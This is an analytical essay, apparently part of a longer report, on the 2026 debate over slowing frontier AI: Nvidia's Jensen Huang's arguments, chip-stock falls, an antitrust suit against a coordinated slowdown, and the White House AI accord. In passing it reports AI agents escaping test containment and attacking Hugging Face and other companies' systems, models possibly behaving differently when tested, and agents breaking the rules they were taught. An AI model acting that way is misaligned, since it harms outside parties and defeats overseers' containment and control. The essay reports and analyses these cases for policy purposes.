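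Karpf is therefore wrong about what Amodei ultimately wants but largely right about what existed on September 12. Anthropic still decided how fast to go. Its evaluators could tell the public if it broke its commitments, which might embarrass the company and alarm its customers, but they could not make it stop. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, just as it had withdrawn its promise to pause less than seven months earlier.

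## Nvidia's case against slowing in 2026

On September 15, 2026, three days after publishing his plan, Amodei defended it in a keynote at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. Later in the keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told AI companies to run as fast as they could. "We don't need any new laws," he said, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Huang had attacked Amodei's forecasts and supposed motives in 2025, and now he was also arguing against a proposed slowdown.

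### From "warning is good" to "0%"

In January Huang said on a podcast that well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" by predicting the end of the world, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. He still thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely. Asked at Nvidia's technology conference in March how Anthropic could have handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon better, he replied, "Warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By May he was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex", according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (2026).

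On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reported an interview in which Huang urged officials not to base policy on "science fiction". He called the idea that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He also said some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage".

On September 6 Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. He added that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were "coming online next", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns earlier that day. On September 10 Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much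 about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

After Dreamforce, Huang went to a summit that King Charles had convened in Scotland, where he said companies should hold back anything that was not ready and projected that Nvidia's chip sales would double, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*. On September 18, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* previewed an interview in which he said he wanted the industry to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" and put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%. He called the warnings irresponsible. It made no sense to him that the people building AI were spreading fear of it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior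 reasons", as Hong (2026) quoted him in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He added that he did not know their motives.

Huang's tone had hardened since March, but his advice to developers changed less than some coverage suggested. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted his CBS remarks with his earlier view that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control. Huang had expressed that view at Dreamforce three days before the CBS preview. He also told CBS that companies should go fast "but not faster than we should". He held both views at once, so a fair test of his case has to consider them together.

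### Fear and adoption

Huang's oldest argument, which he made to Axios in July, is that the United States will lose more by scaring workers and companies away from AI than by using it. He also thinks frightening forecasts can leave the country short of critical workers. In a podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein published on September 23, he gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. If students had followed it, hospitals would now have too few radiologists.

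That is a real harm, and Huang's explanation of why such forecasts fail is sensible. He distinguishes a task from a job, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*. A radiologist reads scans but also talks to other doctors, chooses further tests and takes responsibility for a diagnosis, so software that reads scans well may leave the radiologist plenty to do. So far the US labor market fits Huang's account better than Amodei's.

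But this argument against bad job forecasts has little bearing on how fast developers should build new models. A hospital can adopt today's models while OpenAI spends another year on the next one. Fear did not visibly reduce spending on AI either. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the quarter that ended on October 25, and that quarter included the employees' petition, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Customers order chips long in advance, so any effect might appear later.

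Nvidia's own plans also weaken the argument. According to Dina's *Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe AI* (2026), the company has been building a team to vet AI agents before customers deploy them, because it believes a lack of trust limits adoption more than a lack of capability does. If Nvidia is right, credible outside checks should help American companies adopt AI, even if the checks delay some models.

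### Going fast and being safe

At Dreamforce, Huang called speed versus safety "a false choice" and described safety as "an engineering problem". Times of Oman's *Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei bat for AI safety and transparency* (2026) printed his remarks at length. He said developers should first build test environments that are themselves safe, then test their systems in them and hold back any product they are not confident about. In London in October, he added that the industry should accelerate its work on containment and monitoring, because AI does the monitoring.

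He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expected the laboratories' split to reverse, and thought the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold, according to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

Suppose a laboratory devotes 80 of its 100 units of effort to capability and 20 to verification. Flipping those shares without adding resources would cut capability work to 20 units, a quarter of what it was. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since some capability work is wasteful, but this would still be a form of pacing. To keep 80 units on capability at a 20% share, the laboratory would need 400 units in total and would devote 320 of them to verification, sixteen times as much as before. The laboratory can therefore avoid trading speed for safety only if it obtains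 far more resources, and much of the increase would be computing, which Nvidia sells.

Money might not be enough, because verifying a model differs from verifying a chip. Engineers can write down exactly what a circuit should do and check the design against it. Nobody has written a comparable specification of good behavior for a general AI system, and Pachocki reported in September that OpenAI's main method of checking its models' intentions was getting weaker. With more computing, a laboratory can run many more tests, but its researchers still have to work out what to test for and whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

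Huang is right that faster safety engineering is good and that stronger AI can help with it. Amodei and Pachocki say much the same, but they disagree with him about whether safety work can keep up while AI systems advance at full speed.

### What holding back a product would prevent

Huang conceded more to his opponents than the slogan "as fast as we can" implies. At Dreamforce he told companies to pace themselves until they were confident in a product, and to "take a pause" if at any point they felt out of control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had defined pacing in much the same way.

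Most of his examples, however, concerned the decision to release, and that test would not have prevented two incidents in which the harm came before there was a product to hold back. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Google has since confirmed a similar episode, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Its Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of three real companies. Google did not consider the episode a case of misalignment and said Gemini stopped each time it recognized that the systems were real.

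Huang gave a better answer when Klein asked him about the July incident. He said it had revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Testers must isolate agents properly, and a program must be told clearly what it must not do in pursuit of its goal. He added that if laboratories say they have no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", which is more drastic than anything Amodei proposed in his essay.

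That answer covers development, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a laboratory had lost control. OpenAI believed its test environment was closed until its models got out of it. A laboratory that waits until it *feels* out of control may wait too long, and it has commercial reasons not to notice. Anthropic's 2023 promise, since abandoned, had the same weakness, though Anthropic had defined some thresholds in advance. Huang did tell Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors, who could catch some of what a laboratory misses.

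Huang says a company should pause when it lacks confidence in its systems. If developers took this rule literally, they might already have to slow down. Pachocki had already doubted that any laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for long, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had admitted that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Huang would presumably reply that they should fix this or stop on their own, without asking anyone else to stop. He told Klein that nobody was pushing the laboratories to ship untested products.

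Altman said something similar at Dreamforce. The public gets scared, he said, when companies promise to be responsible only if other companies are, and "there should be no qualifier on that". This is hard to fault as a moral standard, but it is a weak prediction of how companies will behave. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone because of what its rivals might do. Competition can also push a company to train faster even when nothing pushes it to ship an untested product.

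In October, Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying a customer who was building unsafe AI. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, adding that he would talk to the customer first, because Nvidia does not run other people's companies and its technology is general-purpose. He also said the current level of worry was not warranted.

Frontier training depends on chips, so a supplier could be a powerful check on it by refusing to sell them. Nvidia has turned customers away before. In 2025 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and after tighter vetting more than half of its previous customers in the region could no longer buy. Cutting off a frontier developer would be much harder. Nvidia had invested in OpenAI and agreed to guarantee its leases, so refusing to sell OpenAI chips would damage Nvidia's own investment. Nvidia would also have to find out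 what was happening inside the laboratory, and a customer that lost access to its chips could turn to AMD or Google.

### A 0% chance

Huang claims that predictions of catastrophe have no basis in science. He told Klein that Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction was not grounded in research, and that it was irresponsible to say such things. Huang also claims that the chance of catastrophe is zero, at least by 2030, and he tends to conflate the two claims.

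The first claim is fair but incomplete. Nobody can calculate a figure like 10% from measurements, and experts' guesses vary enormously. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is also a reason to trust his forecasts a little less. But science cannot support a figure of 0% either. The risk is unknown, and people who face an unknown risk of something terrible usually take some precautions.

The denial also extends only to 2030, which is reasonable because Coxon had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many people who worry about AI would agree that extinction by then is very unlikely, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the next ten years. The case for pacing does not depend on extinction. The botnet that Amodei feared in September would do enormous damage, but the world would survive it.

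Huang's statement that AGI had arrived makes his certainty harder to understand. He did not define AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs one of the tests cited for Astra, reported that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the foundation's standard version, and said it was not claiming AGI. If Huang was wrong, he was exaggerating the product of one of his biggest customers. If he was right, companies had been running systems as capable as people at a huge range of work for only three days when he posted, which is too little experience to rule anything out for the next four years.

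At Dreamforce he said that AI was complicated but "ultimately a computing system". That is true, but a computing system can still be dangerous, as the software that attacked Hugging Face was.

### Existing law

Huang thinks new regulation is unnecessary because the market already punishes bad products. He told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products also face civil and possibly criminal liability. Market pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm and can take business elsewhere. But Hugging Face, which was attacked in July, was not a customer for the prototype that attacked it. A victim like that can sue, which gives developers some reason to contain their tests. However, courts act only after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

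He also told CBS, in a criticism of the laboratories, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He told Klein it was new to him for company heads to want exemptions from antitrust or product-liability rules in order to slow down.

Huang has a point about antitrust, because agreements between rivals to hold back products usually hurt customers, and Amodei's plan involves coordination among competitors. An exemption limited to safety and supervised by the government would be less risky than a broad one. But Huang was wrong to say that the laboratories were not asking for more laws. In June Amodei had proposed a federal agency that could block a model's release, and in September he wanted governments to make every frontier company accept outside evaluators.

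Huang and Altman disagreed less. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), a French report on the conference, concluded that Altman, Huang and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, all preferred self-regulation to legal limits. It also reported that all three had rejected slowing down, which overstates Altman's opposition. He told the audience he wanted companies to coordinate so that they had "enough time to do this safely".

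Huang's own remedy may need a new law. He says "we" would have to shut down a laboratory that could not contain its experiments, but he does not say who would have the authority to do so. A bipartisan bill then before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if an advanced system showed signs of escaping control in a way that could cause a catastrophe. 鲍's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, a Chinese report on Huang's speech, described the bill as one of several targeted proposals in Congress, which had not passed a general AI law like the European Union's.

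### Who gains from the alarm, and who gains from the race

Huang's suspicion of the developers' motives has some support. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its June article about a possible slowdown days after confidentially filing to go public, and puts the company's value at $965 billion. A company that warns its product may be too powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and its promise to be careful makes it look safe to own. Critics have long called this "doom marketing".

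Some of those critics don't sell chips. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) collected several of their comments. Yann LeCun recalled that in 2019 Amodei had considered GPT-2, a very weak model by later standards, too dangerous to publish. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thought companies talked about extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons.

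Nvidia has at least as much at stake on the other side. It sells more chips when developers race to build larger models, and Huang joked at the Goldman Sachs conference about the return on its investments in customers: "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in." Nvidia could also profit from safety work, since evaluation and monitoring use chips. In October it promised $250 million in computing, rather than cash, for British research on the safety of AI agents. A cap on training compute is therefore a greater threat to Nvidia than slower, heavily tested development.

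Huang's accusation is also hard to reconcile with his own argument about fear. At the Goldman Sachs conference he said companies want customers to be "hysterical" about their products and line up to buy them, but in July he had said that fear drives companies and workers away from AI. Both effects are possible, since a bank frightened of hackers may buy security software while a frightened office worker avoids chatbots. If both occur, though, alarm is a much less reliable sales method than he suggested, and a developer that wants to sell to everyone takes a risk by spreading it.

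More importantly, a speaker's financial interest does not refute their argument. If Huang says that existing law covers unsafe products, his shares have no bearing on whether it does. The same is true of Amodei's claim that outside evaluators could make promises verifiable. People with money at stake often know the subject best, and dismissing them all would exclude almost everyone in this dispute.

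Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Huang gave no evidence for the 0% figure, and Pachocki's "strong expectation" of recursive self-improvement rests on results that only OpenAI can see, so both claims deserve some skepticism. Hugging Face independently detected the July attack, so OpenAI did not invent that problem to create demand, and reports of it deserve much less skepticism.

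A speaker who has an interest in the outcome can still be sincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was plainly "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he addressed people's fears specifically. Two weeks later, Huang came closer to doing that when he spoke with Klein than he had in any of his shorter remarks.

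### Did other suppliers agree?

Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, described the split as one between the companies building frontier AI and "the supplier that sells them the chips". The singular "supplier" is accurate because, among chip suppliers, the case against slowing came from Nvidia, and largely from Huang himself.

The positions of other companies that provide computing were harder to classify, partly because some also build models. Google designs its own AI chips, yet Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of its AI laboratory, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". Microsoft rents out computing on a large scale, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed broader third-party testing in an internal memo and said that companies must take time to make the technology safe. The two men did not side with Huang, but they also did not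 promise to buy or sell fewer chips.

AMD and Broadcom also sell AI processors and share Nvidia's interest in rising demand. AMD's agreement with OpenAI gives it a particular reason to want OpenAI to keep building. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, asked the Senate for light regulation in May 2025, more than a year before any leading developer proposed pacing. Neither her testimony nor AMD's orders show that she shared Huang's view of Amodei's plan.

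## How investors, business leaders and the courts reacted

Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell on Monday, September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. That Friday, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, over what they called an illegal agreement to slow down.

### The fall in chip shares

Nvidia closed 3.3% lower that Monday, AMD 4%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The main indexes moved much less, as the closing figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) show:

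| Index | Fall | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 0.29% | 52,421 |
| S&P 500 | 0.48% | 7,620 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 0.56% | 26,186 |

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell almost 6% that morning, while some of the biggest spenders on AI gained. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%.

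Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell data-center equipment far more than those that buy it. He told Roytburg that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had, while Nvidia would lose their orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that China was not slowing down. Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

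Investors had other bad news that day. Oil cost more than $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. These pressures could easily explain the Nasdaq's half-percent fall, but unlike Luria's account, they do not explain why chipmakers fell while several of their largest customers rose.

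The much larger falls of October and November had mainly other causes. On November 5 the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. That record must have been around 27,600, or about 5% above the close on September 14, so the market had more than recovered after the calls to slow down. The chip index lost a quarter of its value over the two months, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters linked the November drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data-center construction. A deliberate slowdown could add to the worry about returns.

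### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American competition law rests on the idea that customers do better when companies compete for them. If competitors agree to produce less, prices rise, and none of them has to fear losing customers to the others. An agreement to delay better products can do similar harm. Someone who pays for a chatbot gets a weaker model for longer and cannot switch to a better one, because rivals have delayed theirs too.

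Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies get no chance to justify them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

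Even under the rule of reason, a safety purpose may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges assume that Congress has already decided in favor of competition, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that competition is too dangerous in its industry.

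Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with the engineers, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. That difference is smaller than it seems, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The developers' better argument is that a pause could cover only models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, whereas the engineers had banned competitive bidding on all jobs, however safe.

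Even a company that eventually won that argument could spend years in court, facing the risk of triple damages, lawsuits from customers, and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal government's lead. In August, Just Security described how this uncertainty affects ordinary security work. The law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers directly contact their counterparts at a rival, even about a flaw that affects both companies' models.

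In the earlier example of two laboratories, slowing down became the better choice only once there was a penalty for racing. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help prove that the developers made an agreement and what its terms were.

This is why Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories, "or at least enable" their discussions, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

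### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in Northern California on September 18. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this gives subscribers less for their money. They are seeking an injunction against the agreement and treble damages, which are three times whatever loss they can prove.

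The complaint contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs reconstruct it like this:

1. On September 12 Amodei proposed in his essay that developers coordinate.
2. Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted by endorsing the essay in public the same day.
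3. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs also cite the exchange about a waiver. They treat Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

Musk had written only "Dario is right." Lehane's statement is much more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing on speed. Later in September, OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Talking about a pause is not the same as agreeing to one. In a case like this, plaintiffs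 must first persuade the judge that the facts they describe make an agreement plausible, and showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough.

The subscribers would also have trouble calculating a loss. To win damages, they would have to show that better models would have reached them sooner without the agreement, but Luria had said four days before they sued that nobody was slowing down yet. An injunction may be easier to justify, since it requires only a threatened loss.

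Like Karpf, the plaintiffs object to companies setting the pace of AI development by themselves. They do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The court had issued no known ruling by early December 2026.

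### Slowing down with less legal risk

A company can avoid most of this trouble by not making an agreement. The possible forms of pacing differ a good deal in legal risk:

| Form of pacing | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company delays its own model by its own decision | Low, because Section 1 requires an agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test holds back another company's product |
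| Competitors sign an agreement to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se | They also need a way to catch cheats |
| A law makes every developer stop at a defined threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | A legislature has to pass it |

OpenAI acted unilaterally when it slowed its Astra models in August. Altman said at Dreamforce that there should be "no qualifier" on a company's promise to be responsible, which was also sound legal advice, whether or not he meant it that way. If a company offers to pause on the condition that its rivals do too, as Anthropic did in June, the rivals could accept and create a private deal. In November Amodei concentrated on proposals for legislation and on steps that Anthropic could take alone, both of which are legally safer than such a deal.

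Some lawyers see more room for cooperation. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several routes already give companies varying degrees of protection for joint safety work. The paper *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that AI developers could form a professional body, like the one American doctors have, with an ethical code that forbids members to build unsafe AI. A court might then apply the rule of reason, provided that the code did not directly affect prices or output. A rule about careful testing might meet that condition, but a limit on how fast companies may improve their models is hard to describe as anything except a limit on output.

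### Little support for an exemption

In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked in September only for a narrow waiver for conversations. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," repeating the old charge of regulatory capture. The charge is stronger here than it was against California's safety law, because an exemption would let the leading companies decide together how fast each competes.

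Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant an antitrust exemption to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, though. A law that slowed every developer would make an exemption largely unnecessary, but a company that doubts Congress will pass such a law has reason to ask for both. Critics on the left also objected, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

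Almost none of the antitrust specialists questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favored a special exemption. Most wanted something milder. Several wanted guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department, which can tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One panelist recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. Another argued that the best policy was for government to regulate AI directly.

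The two agencies had been asking for comments on new guidance since February. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create "safe harbors" (defined kinds of conduct that they would not prosecute) for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Such guidance would help researchers who want to warn a rival about a security flaw. It would do less to protect companies that agreed to pause, because private parties could still sue, as the customers in *Buist* did.

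### Investors in the developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI, had written to the agencies in April. In *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), it supported safe harbors for testing AI and for sharing information about misuse. But it wanted exchanges of companies' plans for "price, output, and innovation" to "remain highly suspect". Developers could hardly coordinate their pace without discussing those plans.

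Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, while Anthropic reportedly still planned to list that autumn. Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on that basis will expect fast growth, and they could be disappointed if Anthropic slowed down but its rivals did not. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to prefer a coordinated slowdown to slowing down alone.

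### Microsoft's approach to control

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and a seller of AI to other businesses, focused on human control. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did the opposite. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models, and planned for a revised version to guide its development from 2027. Getting models to follow such rules is also harder than writing them, since OpenAI's agents in July broke principles that the company had taught them.

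In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised customers to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, The Next Web reported. He also argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. Companies already limit what trusted employees can access and record what they do, so customers could follow much of this advice without waiting for a breakthrough in alignment.

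Under Nadella's approach, an AI agent can still do a lot of damage before a person notices. The approach also does little to address the speed of development, because a customer can restrict a model's access and still want a more capable model next month. It protects companies that use AI from the models they buy, and Microsoft could recommend it without asking any developer to slow down.

### "What do they have to gain?"

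On September 27 the Associated Press examined what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told reporter Garance Burke that the companies appeared to want public favor and the chance to set their own safety rules. Burke linked this to the midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors hoped to make from stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

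Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable talking about unproven threats than present ones. Her example was military AI systems, which "are already used to kill people". ABC News listed surveillance, the environmental effects of data centers and uncontrolled hacking incidents as other subjects the companies might prefer to avoid. Hacking does not belong on that list, because Amodei had made the Hugging Face attack one of his two reasons for slowing down. Shoker has a better case on military AI, since Amodei's plan for pacing covers how companies build models, not how armies use existing ones.

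The experts' main point holds whatever the executives privately wanted. Amodei asked for compulsory rules, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation, so whatever the companies adopted voluntarily could become the standard by default. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that laboratories needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate them, but the companies would then choose their own auditors.

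## How governments responded

The Trump administration rejected a pause before Amodei published his plan for pacing. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI, "then nothing else matters," Axios reported. By early December the administration had obtained voluntary promises of safety checks from six companies and opened a channel to China for AI incidents, but had not limited how fast AI capabilities could grow.

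### Trump's first answers

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay on the evening of September 14 in three posts on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also spoke that month of "very negative forces" and a "hoax", and he called Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference.

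Trump's one legal argument was that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies. Those powers exist, but they don't apply well to the July incident, because criminal hacking laws generally punish people who break into a computer on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI had meant its models to attack Hugging Face. A class action in California is testing whether a developer is liable even without that intent. The suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer-fraud law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

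### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration wanted to see powerful models before their public release. Trump's June order gave the government 30 days for a preliminary review, and the administration's pre-release review in place in August was voluntary.

On September 29, Trump invited the heads of the AI industry to a lunch that resulted in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his name for all AI.) Trump signed the one-page document with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Huang and Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor to judge whether the controls worked, and a board committee to read the internal and external auditors'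 reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then circulated a draft that Huang helped promote. The heads of the two developers most closely associated with the case for slowing down therefore had to work from a text by an executive who opposed slowing down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

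Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting a California law that lawmakers had written, but he did not object to an accord that one of the largest AI companies had drafted for itself. His position is consistent if he cares mainly about costs to smaller firms, since the accord imposes none on them. However, a company has more opportunity to make rules convenient for itself when it writes them than when it supports a law.

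On the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a good reason to doubt that an internal team will be enough, and a good argument for the board committee, because executives find it harder to ignore a warning that reaches independent directors.

Trump was skeptical of outside inspection. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He is right that it is hard, which suggests that auditors need to spend a long time inside a company. Vice President Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

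### The deadlines of December 3

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed the dates they agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
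| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This addresses what went wrong in July more directly than anything else the administration did. But the companies set the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and holding a meeting.

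The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a firm that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force.

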